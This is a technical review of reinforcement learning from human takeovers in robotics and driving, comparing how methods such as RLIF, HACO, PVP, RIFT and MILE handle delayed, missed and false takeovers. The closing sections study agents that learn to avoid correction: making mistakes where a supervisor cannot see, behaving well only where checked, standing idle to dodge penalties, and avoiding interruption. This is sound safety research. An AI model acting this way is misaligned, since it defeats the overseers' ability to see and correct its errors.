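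MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback as the action's advantage over the current policy's average. Suppose that at $s_1$ braking is worth 0, lifting off the throttle is worth −0.4 and holding speed is worth −0.9. Lifting off then has an advantage of 0.5 for a car that almost always holds its speed, so a trainer would praise it, but an advantage of −0.4 for a car that almost always brakes, so the trainer would criticise it. The trainer has to estimate the policy by watching the car.

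If takeovers follow the same pattern, both kinds of stored label can go out of date. A supervisor might let a beginner lift off the throttle, because that's progress, but later take over when a better driver does the same thing. RLIF's old reward of 0 is then too high. In the early case, the old −1 is too low. Suppose the car entered fast 100 times while it failed to brake 80% of the time, and the supervisor took over at $s_1$ on 80 of those drives. After the car improves, it enters fast another 100 times, with 10 takeovers. The average reward for entering fast in the buffer is now −0.45, although the current figure is −0.1. Raising the average to −0.2 would take 600 fast entries at the new takeover rate instead of 100, and the car may never make them, because its policy now favors entering slowly.

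The simplest response is to discard old feedback. COACH updates its policy as feedback arrives and doesn't train on a growing store of old labels. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges when the feedback equals the current policy's advantage. Feedback on an older policy generally doesn't meet that condition. But collecting takeovers requires a lot of human effort. Pronovost and colleagues call the reuse of old data a major practical benefit of off-policy learning, though their written procedure starts each round with an empty dataset, so earlier data affects later rounds only through the policy.

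Giving old labels less weight is a compromise. With a tenth of the weight on the first 100 fast entries, the average in the example becomes −0.16. The transitions can keep their full weight, since braking has the same effect as before.

Relabelling is more precise. A designer could run the current policy in each state where a takeover began, and remove the old penalty if the policy now proposes roughly what the supervisor did. For the early takeover at $s_1$, this would correctly remove the penalty on the fast entry once the car has learned to brake. For a late takeover, it could remove a valid penalty, because the policy can propose a good action at $s_3$ and still make the error at $s_1$. Relabelling also requires good corrections, which RLIF was designed not to need.

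HACO's cost value partly updates itself, as in the kerb example, but HACO's comparisons and PVP's labels don't. In the *Q-OIL* data, people's corrections and the final policy often solved the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from opposite sides, and both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A −1 from early in training can therefore remain on an action that has become part of a good solution.

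### Missed takeovers

In RLIF, a missed takeover gives a bad action a reward of 0, the same as a good one. Occasional misses only weaken the evidence against the bad action. If a supervisor who otherwise takes over promptly misses 40% of the errors at $s_1$, holding speed there has a value of −0.6, while braking still has a value of 0. If the supervisor never notices a particular kind of error, RLIF can't distinguish that error from good driving.

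A missed takeover can also end in a crash, and RLIF's labels contain no penalty for crashing. Suppose the supervisor takes over for no reason on 5% of steps, like the simulated supervisor of Luo and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99, even perfect driving then has an expected discounted total of about −5 over a long drive. If a crash ends the drive and brings no further penalties, its value is 0, which is better. A penalty of −1 for crashing would not change that ranking. In practice, the supervisor would take over before most crashes, which would lower the value of driving towards one, but a designer should still add an explicit crash penalty larger than the expected total penalty from driving on.

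When a simulated drive ends before a delayed takeover can happen, Pronovost and colleagues still record the takeover, but at the final step. Zhu and colleagues automatically give the worst grade, 4, to a crash that happens without a supervisor.

Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent is behaving as the supervisor wants. PVP's loss is more neutral, because it doesn't label steps without a takeover. If the supervisor misses a takeover, the erroneous action gets its value from the steps that follow, and that value can be high if the supervisor has demonstrated good driving there. HACO's proxy value also gives no direct credit to steps without a takeover, and their takeover cost is 0.

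EIL does read silence as approval, and the way it combines contradictory labels makes this worse. An action with some good and some bad labels has a loss of

$$(1-p)\max(0,\,Q-B) + p\,\max(0,\,B-Q)$$

where $p$ is the share of bad labels. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, the minimum is at $Q = B$. In a lookup table, an error that the supervisor misses 5% of the time therefore gets the same score as a good action that is wrongly marked 5% of the time. A learner that averaged its labels could easily tell them apart. EIL can do so only through features that the actions share with others, or through the supervisor's corrections.

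*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* assigns outcomes only to the steps after the last takeover, but this doesn't solve the problem either. If the supervisor misses an error and the robot succeeds by luck, the error counts as part of a success, although the method's step-by-step weights may reduce the credit it gets.

### Random takeovers

If takeovers are equally likely at every step, their timing contains no information about the agent's actions, and RLIF's penalties assign no blame to any action. If short, independent takeovers occur on 5% of steps, a method that labels the 15 steps before each takeover as bad will label about 54% of the agent's steps that way. All actions are still equally likely to get a bad label, but the few informative labels are harder to find among so many others.

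HACO and PVP can learn well from random takeovers, because each takeover is also a demonstration. A takeover changes little if the agent would have done the same thing as the supervisor. Otherwise the agent learns to copy the supervisor, which helps when the supervisor drives well. HACO depends on its cosine cost for this. When Li and colleagues used a constant cost instead, their car ended up unable to move, which they blamed on badly timed takeovers.

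If the supervisor drives poorly and takes over at random, HACO and PVP learn to drive poorly. RLIF can tolerate a poor driver, but it needs sensibly timed takeovers. A designer who can't count on sensible timing is therefore better off with a supervisor who drives well and a method that learns from the driving, such as HACO or PVP.

### The timing assumptions compared

In the table, PPL stands for Predictive Preference Learning.

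| Method | Step labelled | Late takeovers | Early takeovers | Must the correction be good? | Is silence read as approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLIF | Last step before the takeover | Finds the error after more takeovers | Penalises an earlier action, which may be sound | No, if poor corrections lead to more takeovers | Yes, but later penalties can lower the step's value |
| HACO | Overridden action: cost at onset, comparison throughout | Blames the error only while the agent's later proposals are bad | Labels the expected error if the agent proposes it | Yes | Partly: no takeover cost, but no direct credit |
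| PVP | Both actions at every takeover step | Can give the error credit | Labels the expected error if the agent proposes it | Yes, and consistent | In the paper's reasoning, but not as a label |
| EIL | Last 15 steps before the takeover | Marks the error if it falls inside the window | Marks only earlier actions | Yes | Yes, outside the window |
| Res-HIL | Last 3 steps before the takeover | Can pass blame back beyond the window | Penalises only earlier actions | Yes, because the policy copies it | Partly: no penalty, but the task reward also counts |
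| PPL | Takeover steps and predicted states after them | Doesn't reach the error | Labels the error if it falls within the prediction | Yes, for the length of the prediction | No |

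## What records of real takeovers and tests with delay show

In most of Luo and colleagues' experiments, a simulated supervisor looks at one proposed action and decides whether to step in. People seem to judge more by how the last several steps went, so it is harder to tell which step deserves the penalty. The evidence for this comes from small studies with real people, while the more systematic tests of delayed, false and missed takeovers all used simulated supervisors.

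### When people took over

The most detailed records come from *Q-OIL*. Eight people who already knew how to teleoperate a robot supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. Their 24 runs contain about 200,000 steps, and they controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

To find out what set the takeovers apart, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking an action and then following that policy, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of following it from the start. They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action in the same state, which is close to what RLIF's simulated supervisor does. The ratio was nearly identical at takeovers and elsewhere. Then they measured progress over the last $k$ steps:

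$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and on every task.

The reward helps explain the difference. The robot earns it only by finishing the task, so a state $n$ steps from success is worth about $\gamma^n$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step still has 99% of the value of the best action. Luo and colleagues' supervisor usually stepped in when an action's value was below 97% of the best action's, and a single action would have to waste four steps to fall that low. A robot can therefore waste one step after another without crossing this threshold, even though anyone watching can see that it's making no progress.

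The participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the finding partly reflects those instructions. The tasks also took place on a simulated tabletop, where nothing was at risk. A safety driver has good reason to react to a single action, such as a swerve towards a kerb, so the pattern may be weaker in driving.

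The researchers built a simple model of the supervisor from this finding, in which a takeover is more likely when progress over the last $k$ steps is below a threshold. They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps, using the same settings for all participants and tasks, and nine steps predicted takeovers best. The fitted threshold is −0.158, so progress falls below it only when there is a clear loss of value, and not when the robot merely stands still.

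The next table compares this model with two others on recorded human takeovers. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, at the true takeover rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress over nine steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

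The value of the current action helps predict takeovers, but less than recent progress does. Even the progress model's takeover predictions are wrong more than four times out of five, so much of what makes people step in remains unexplained. The comparison may also overstate the progress model's advantage, because the paper describes both its tuning data and its test data as held out, and these may be the same data.

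### Supervisors who add up errors or expect them

Zhu and colleagues built a similar idea into LfDI, their method for learning from delayed takeovers. They assume that the supervisor has a private sense of how bad each action is, $c^*(s,a)$, and takes over when the total for a recent window of $w$ steps passes a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a car drifts slightly, adding 0.1 to the total at each step, and the window is 30 steps. A supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over after 11 steps, and one with a threshold of 2 after 21. A supervisor with a threshold of 4 never reacts to the drift, because the total for the window can't exceed 3. A single error of 5 would make all three take over immediately.

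This rule also lets LfDI compare two stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover had a total error above the supervisor's threshold at the time, while a stretch without one had a total at or below the threshold. So if the threshold was at least as high during the takeover stretch as during the other, the takeover stretch must contain more error. The comparisons only give an order, which many different costs can fit. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the supervisor's actions and train the cost to equal the size of the noise. Without this second source of training, the car crashed or left the road on 99% of highway drives.

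MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, puts the supervisor's expectations at the centre instead. A person usually has to decide before seeing what the robot does next, so the model compares the person's own action $a_h$ with what the person expects from the robot:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is what the person thinks the robot's policy is, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With $c = 1$, a person whose action is worth 2 more than the action they expect from the robot takes over 84% of the time. This falls to 50% if the difference is 1 and 16% if there is no difference. The formula doesn't include the action the robot actually proposes, so a supervisor who expects the car to hold its speed may take over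 from a car that was about to brake, as in the early takeovers described above.

MILE needs neither a reward nor TD learning. If people choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log-probabilities. A single policy network can then represent both what the supervisor would do and how much better that would be than the robot's expected action. This network and a second one, which represents the supervisor's mental picture of the robot, are trained on the supervisor's actions and on whether a takeover occurred at each step. Steps without a takeover therefore count as evidence that the robot was doing well enough. But the model attributes each takeover to the state in which it happens, so it doesn't assign blame to an earlier mistake.

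Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people supervising a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The model predicted their takeovers better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicts no takeover. With a takeover rate of 30% to 40%, that rule is right 60% to 70% of the time.

MILE's success and the *Q-OIL* records can both hold, even though MILE's model uses only the current state, because the state can show a stall that the value of the next action doesn't. For example, a person can see from a camera image of a block jammed against the rim that the attempt is going badly. The study also didn't compare MILE with a model that has memory. Korkmaz and Bıyık name the missing history as a limitation, and mention people who wait to see whether the robot will fail in a way it can recover from.

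### Where a penalty lands after a loss of progress

If people react to lost progress, a one-step penalty still falls on the right action when the robot keeps repeating the same mistake. Suppose a gripper pushes against the rim of a hole without moving, and the supervisor takes over after nine pushes. RLIF then records eight pushes with a reward of 0 and one with −1, all from practically the same state. The average is −0.11, so pushing ranks below any known action that frees the gripper and avoids the takeover. The penalty is weaker than it would be if the supervisor had taken over sooner.

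The penalty often falls on the wrong action when the robot makes one serious mistake and then starts to recover. In an invented example, a robot carrying a can drops it 20 steps from the goal. Having to pick the can up again puts the robot 60 steps from the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value falls from 0.82 to 0.55. Under the nine-step model from *Q-OIL*, progress then stays below the threshold for nine steps, even if every action after the drop is the best one available. A takeover in the first of those steps gives the −1 to the drop. In any of the other eight, RLIF penalises a good recovery action, and TD learning has to pass the blame back to the drop, as it does after other late takeovers.

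A nine-step window would always mark the drop, but it would also mark up to eight good actions. The learner could stop blaming those actions only after drives in which the same recovery led to no takeover. The nine-step length fits only this model, which still predicts individual takeovers poorly. A fixed window has to match the period over which the supervisor judges progress, which Zhu and colleagues assumed was 30 steps in driving.

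They compared LfDI with window labelling on three simulated roads, using takeovers from real people. For EIL, they tried windows of 5 and 30 steps and settled on a version that treats steps as good only if they are outside the 30-step window. The next table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Road | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
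| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, EIL did worse than HG-DAgger, which ignores the timing. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL rewards driving that didn't lead to a takeover, and delayed takeovers make some of that driving look safer than it was. On the other two roads, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so a poorly fitting window doesn't always hurt performance.

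LfDI did better on the highway, but it used more information and a lot of human work. The supervisors took over more than 2,200 times and graded their own delays. LfDI also learned from drives without a supervisor. When Zhu and colleagues left those drives out, the failure rate rose from 34% to 50%. When they replaced the supervisors' grades with the rough delay levels the supervisors had been aiming for, it rose to 58%. Both figures are well below HG-DAgger's 85%. The comparison supports learning which earlier actions to blame over blaming a fixed window before each takeover, but it doesn't test how well TD learning assigns blame, because it doesn't include RLIF, HACO or PVP.

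### How good people's corrections were

HACO and PVP place less weight on timing, but they rank the supervisor's action above the robot's at every step of a takeover. In the *Q-OIL* data, the supervisor's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, according to the reference values. The ranking would therefore be wrong for 30% to 48% of each participant's labelled pairs.

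The researchers also estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after a person's action and how many it would need after the best action. The ratio of the first to the second averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 in full demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than it was at the start of the takeover.

These figures probably understate somewhat how well people did. The reference policy learned its own way of doing each task, so its value function may underrate a good grasp from the other side. People also take over when the robot is already in trouble and harder to control well. Still, the same people decided when to take over and made the corrections, and they did neither reliably.

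### Training with people in the loop

Four participants then supervised six learning methods on two of the simulated tasks, in 48 runs total. RLIF failed to learn either task within the budget of 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. HG-DAgger made some progress, and the paper's method, Q-OIL, did best.

RLIF's failure here isn't clear evidence against its penalties. HIL, which adds takeovers to ordinary reinforcement learning with a task reward, also failed, so the budget may have been too small for methods that start by learning values. RLIF did learn from a person in Luo and colleagues' robot tests, but those attempts lasted at most 50 steps, while one of the tasks here took about 400.

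The same six methods were also trained with simulated supervisors. With the progress model, they ranked in exactly the same order as with people. With a supervisor that reacted to single actions, the order changed, favouring HG-DAgger and putting HIL lower. Exact agreement on six methods is unlikely to be luck, though the human ranking rests on only four people and two tasks. These results are a reason to distrust rankings from simulated supervisors that react to single actions, including some of the evidence for RLIF.

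Two tests with simulated supervisors show why Q-OIL stops its bonus for supervised steps from spreading to earlier steps. In a 20-by-20 grid, the researchers trained a single value network on both the task reward and the bonus. The bonus spread to every visited square, including those where the agent had gone wrong, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. On the robot tasks, they varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. As the bonus grew, success fell with a single network but stayed stable with Q-OIL's two separate networks.

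The failure resembles that of the +1 reward per supervised step, which Peng and colleagues abandoned. The failure is weaker evidence about PVP, because PVP's values stop growing after a few steps of a takeover.

On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also fine-tuned a large pretrained policy for two-armed tasks. In 30 trials of putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded 50% of the time with the bonus and never without it. The supervisor took over 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times without it. The policy poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 70% of trials with the bonus and 30% without it, but with only ten trials each, that difference could be luck.

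MILE was trained with a real person in only one experiment, the one with the block and the hole. It reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while HG-DAgger and two weighted imitation methods hardly improved. In simulated tests, MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. But the simulated supervisor took over according to MILE's own formula, so those tests mainly show that the method works when its assumptions about people are correct.

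### Simulated supervisors who react late

Experiments with simulated supervisors can vary the delay while keeping the supervisor's skill the same. Zhu and colleagues did this for HG-DAgger with a simulated humanoid, which is too hard for people to control. With datasets of equal size, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. HG-DAgger doesn't assign blame, so reward probably fell because late takeovers show how to recover from an error but little about how to avoid it. On the long-delay data, LfDI reached 3,863, which recovers about 60% of the loss.

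Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, an earlier version of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, introduced a method called RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning) and later tested it and RLIF with delays. In their setting, the supervisor only presses an emergency stop and never shows the robot what to do. RIFT makes up for the missing information by starting from an existing policy $\pi_0$, such as one that imitates demonstrations, and staying close to it. It maximises

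$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance. With $\omega = 0$, the objective is the same as RLIF's.

The solution is a new policy proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\omega}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action under this objective. If two actions have the same value, the robot keeps its old preference between them, so a robot that steered left 80% of the time still does. If one action leads to more stops, the exponential lowers its probability. In the moon-landing task below, the method amounts to a penalty at each step of 0.2 times the squared distance from the old policy's action. Changing one engine setting by 0.1 therefore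 adds a penalty of only 0.002, compared with 1 for a stop, so the robot can make many small changes but few large ones.

The theory assumes that a stop depends only on the current state and action, and that some policy avoids stops entirely. RIFT also needs a starting policy that contains information the stops don't. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a starting policy only to avoid stops. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

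The comparison used three simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, Half Cheetah, in which a two-legged body must run, and Bipedal Walker. The supervisor stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. RIFT did better than RLIF on all three tasks, most clearly when the supervisor was tolerant and the starting policy was good. Unlike the original, the version of RLIF in these tests does not pull the robot towards the supervisor's behaviour, because the supervisor only stops the robot and never controls it.

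For the delay test, the stop came a fixed number of steps after the error in Lunar Lander. The table shows success rates, with 95% confidence intervals for RLIF:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |

With delays of up to 20 steps, RLIF's results vary too much to show a steady decline, but with a delay of 32 steps it almost never lands. Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so a 32-step delay is about 0.64 seconds, which is within the range MacGlashan and colleagues give for human feedback.

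The collapse probably happens because the penalty falls on the wrong action. Discounting can't explain it, because with RLIF's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty keeps about 72% of its size over 32 steps. In the corridor, the learner could correct misplaced blame by trying the alternatives. A lander with continuous engine settings can't try every alternative over 32 steps, even in the 2.5 million training steps (about 14 hours of flight) that Pronovost and colleagues allowed. As in the side-street example, the lander may also reach the same state with and without an error. Some of the failed policies may have stayed in the air to avoid stops, though this can't be checked because the delay results include success rates but not stop rates.

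RIFT probably holds up because it depends less on finding the faulty action. Late penalties lower the values of many actions after the error by similar amounts. Small errors in the value network can then determine which action RLIF picks, whereas RIFT follows the old policy, which is already fairly good at landing. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a good starting policy can make up for badly placed penalties, not that TD learning linked a penalty to an error 64 steps earlier.

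When a stop ends an attempt, Pronovost and colleagues still include the estimated value of the next state in the update, giving a target of $-1+\gamma V(s')$. When they instead treated the stop as a true end with no future value, the success rate collapsed, even with the stop penalty set to zero. Ending early cut the robot off from the rewards for following its old policy, so it learned to put avoiding stops above everything else. In RLIF, the same mistake would make a stop look better than it is, because the update would leave out any later penalties.

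### False alarms and missed takeovers

In further tests on Lunar Lander, the simulated supervisor sometimes stopped a good flight or failed to stop a bad one. The false-alarm rate is the chance of at least one false alarm during a typical successful attempt, while the miss rate is the chance of missing any given faulty step.

| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 0.99 |
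| False alarm in 60% of attempts | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| False alarm in 90% of attempts | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| False alarm in 99% of attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Misses 60% of faulty steps | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Misses 90% of faulty steps | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of faulty steps | 0.20 | 0.95 |

RLIF's scores have wide confidence intervals, mostly about ±0.2, so only its drop at the highest miss rate is clear. RIFT's results are much steadier, and it loses its advantage only when nearly every good flight ends in a false alarm.

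False alarms harm RIFT more because each one ends the attempt. The lander then rarely gets near the ground, so the data contains little about the part of the flight where landing goes wrong. An ordinary takeover does less harm because the supervisor drives on and then hands back control. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor raised a false alarm on 5% of acceptable steps, so a 200-step attempt would almost certainly include at least one, but RLIF still learned well.

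A miss only weakens the penalty, and a fault that lasts for many steps gives the supervisor many chances to step in. A supervisor with a 99% chance of missing each faulty step still has about a 39% chance of stepping in at least once over 50 of them. That calculation and the tests both assume that misses are independent, but a person who is looking at a phone will miss all 50 steps.

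## When avoiding takeovers is not doing the task well

An agent can find every faulty action that led to a takeover and still fail at its task. RLIF's rewards are 0 or −1, so no policy can total more than 0, and every policy that never prompts a takeover totals exactly 0. If the supervisor tolerates all three, a car that drives carefully to its destination gets the same total as one that circles the car park or one that never sets off. The reward gives the learner no reason to prefer driving to its destination, though demonstrations and the starting policy may tip it that way. Early in training, the reward even favours standing still, because the learner's driving is still poor enough to prompt takeovers.

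### What the supervisor has to object to

To rule out the idle car, the supervisor must treat unnecessary waiting as a fault and take over. Standing still then earns a total reward below 0, so driving without takeovers is strictly better.

How often the supervisor gets an idle car moving also matters. Suppose this happens once every 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still gives a total discounted reward of about −0.58, while a beginner that prompts a takeover every 30 steps gets about −2.87. Standing still gives the higher total until the car can drive for more than 100 steps between takeovers.

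The simulated supervisor in Luo and colleagues' paper judges one action at a time. A supervisor like this may never object to waiting, because each wasted step lowers the value by only about 1%.

RLIF's suboptimality theorem doesn't rule out a car that avoids takeovers by sitting idle. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a good driver would succeed in 50 steps, so the current state is worth 0.605. Each step of waiting loses 0.00605, which a supervisor with that tolerance $\delta$ accepts. The idle car acts differently from the reference policy in every state, so $\epsilon$ is 1. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 0.00605 / 0.01 = 0.605, the entire value of the task.

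People do lose patience, as the participants in *Q-OIL* did when the robot made too little progress. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, published in June, argue that safe but stalled attempts are the main reason people have to take over. Their system steps in automatically when an estimate of task progress, $V$, stops rising. It computes

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\left[\,0.005-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\,\right]$$

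where $V$ runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. As written, the rule triggers when $R_t$ reaches 0, which happens when progress over the last eight steps averages 0.005 per step or less, with recent steps counting more. A motionless robot meets this condition, and so does one that would need more than 200 steps for the whole task. But the rule needs a good estimate of progress, which is the kind of task knowledge that RLIF was meant to do without. Pronovost and colleagues get some of that knowledge from RIFT's starting policy instead.

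### Adding a task reward

The obvious remedy is to reward success as well, but the takeover penalty can still outweigh that reward. Suppose success is worth 1 at step 50, the agent prompts one takeover at step 10 on the way, and the discount factor is 0.99. With a takeover penalty of $\lambda$, trying the task is worth

$$0.99^{50} - 0.99^{10}\lambda = 0.605 - 0.904\lambda.$$

Standing still is worth 0 if the supervisor tolerates it. It becomes preferable once the penalty exceeds 0.605 / 0.904, or about 0.67. The limit changes with the details:

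| Change to the example | Penalty above which standing still is better |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 |
| The attempt succeeds only half the time | 0.33 |
| Takeovers at steps 10 and 30 | 0.37 |
| Success comes at step 200 | 0.15 |
| The takeover lasts ten steps and each one costs $\lambda$ | 0.07 |
| Failing to finish by step 100 costs 1 | 1.07 |

The limit on the penalty is lowest early in training, when takeovers are frequent and success is rare. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time does better by standing still if the penalty is above 0.067. A penalty that suits a competent agent can therefore teach a less trained one to stand still. Iavorskaia and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping Res-HIL's penalties small and capping them in each attempt. A penalty for failing to finish also helps, because it penalizes standing still.

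Deng and colleagues state their objective as task return minus a penalty for human takeovers:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t - \lambda_{\text{int}}\,y_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward and $y_t$ is 1 when a human intervenes at step $t$. The formula doesn't discount the penalty. With HIL-SERL, one of the methods the paper compares, people controlled the robot for 34.3% of steps, which would be about 17 steps of a 50-step attempt. If each of those steps counted as an intervention, a penalty above 0.036 would make standing still preferable in the example.

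Deng and colleagues give no value for this penalty and don't test the effect of changing it. The objective is best read as a statement of their aim. Their experiments tested the automatic system, which steers a stalled robot towards a promising state from earlier attempts. On five tasks with a real arm, average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and human control fell to 14.6% of steps.

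The ablations covered two of the tasks, where the full system succeeded 95% of the time with 11.1% human control. Without the progress trend, success fell to 85% and human control rose to 16.9%. Without the value estimate, the figures were 85% and 18.7%. With 20 test attempts per task, a ten-point drop is only four of the 40 attempts. These results support automatic recovery, but they provide little evidence about a penalty on takeovers. The system can also override the policy after training, so the policy alone may do worse.

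*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) instead trains the robot's policy on the task reward alone and has a separate scheduler decide when to use automatic help. Only the scheduler is penalized, by a fixed amount each time it uses help and also for letting any controller run for a long time. If these penalties are too high, the scheduler may leave the robot struggling, but they can't raise the policy's value estimate for standing still above its estimate for success.

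### Using predicted takeovers only in the policy update

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) keeps takeovers out of both the reward and the value network, or critic. The paper's system, WHIRL, trains a robot hand with 16 joints. A fixed imitation policy proposes each movement, and a second network learns a correction to it.

A separate model predicts the next state, the reward $\hat r$, the probability $\hat d$ that the attempt will end, and the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will be in control at the next step. The critic's training uses the first three predictions but not $\hat p$. The policy's training adds 0.4 times the following score to the action's value:

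$$\hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u$$

Here $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, and the whole score counts for less when $u$ is high. An action that raises the takeover probability by 50 percentage points loses at most 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, while the model's reward for success is 10.

Yin and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the predicted probability separate from the reward. The prediction reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger, so adding it to the reward could change which policy is best and make the robot avoid harmless states. TD learning would also spread the prediction's errors to earlier actions, and the designer would have to balance the prediction against the success reward for each task. Keeping it separate also means it can be ablated on its own.

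A drawback of the separation is that the takeover prediction assigns no blame to the choice of speed in the original corridor, so only the task reward can. Both actions at $s_2$ have a predicted takeover probability of 1, but choosing fast at $s_0$ has a probability of 0, because the operator isn't in control at the next step. The separation is also incomplete, because the critic's backup uses the current policy's next action, and a more cautious policy therefore still changes the values indirectly.

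With the takeover pedal disabled, WHIRL completed 122 of 130 test attempts across five tasks, compared with 93 for a version without the predictive model. On the drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the model.

Yin and colleagues also set the weight on $\hat p$ to zero, while keeping the rest of the model, on two tasks: picking up a LEGO brick and opening a drawer. Takeovers fell more slowly than with full WHIRL, and more slowly still when they removed the whole model. On the drawer task, full WHIRL briefly did worse at first, probably because the takeover predictor had too little data.

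This ablation suggests that penalising predicted takeovers reduces takeovers. It doesn't report task success, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helps the robot do its task. Yin and colleagues also didn't test a version with the prediction in the reward, so their reasons for leaving it out are untested. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running.

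The operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on the object. A motionless hand would never have prompted a takeover, so the task reward and the imitation policy had to keep the hand moving.

### Avoiding correction by other means

A penalty on takeovers rewards anything that makes them rarer, including better driving and making mistakes where the supervisor is unlikely to notice them. Suppose a car is learning to merge and receives a reward of −1 for each takeover. Its attempts at a proper merge still prompt a takeover 30% of the time, while a more dangerous way of merging prompts one only 20% of the time because the supervisor can't see the problem on the screen. The proper merge is therefore worth −0.3 on average and the dangerous one −0.2, so the car learns the dangerous one, even if it has no model of the supervisor's attention.

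Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two incentives to avoid being overridden. An agent may benefit from reaching states where a supervisor is less likely to override it, or from choosing actions that avoid an override in the current state. Either incentive can improve the agent's behaviour or merely help it escape correction.

They tested several algorithms on a small problem with a flawed reward. The agent can do a task in simulation or for real, and in both places it earns 1 more by exploiting the flaw than by doing the task properly. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation and aborts the attempt if the policy would exploit the flaw there. The results were the same in all 100 runs:

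| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts |
| Sarsa, using the executed next action | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw |

Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they found the policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Q-learning earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt call its behaviour arguably preferable because it lets the supervisor see that the reward is flawed. The problem has only three states, so it shows what each algorithm has an incentive to learn, but not how likely a robot is to learn it.

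### Learning neither to seek nor to avoid interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to interrupt an agent during training without teaching it to prevent or provoke interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If this happens on half the trips, the average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person intervened only to protect it from the rain.

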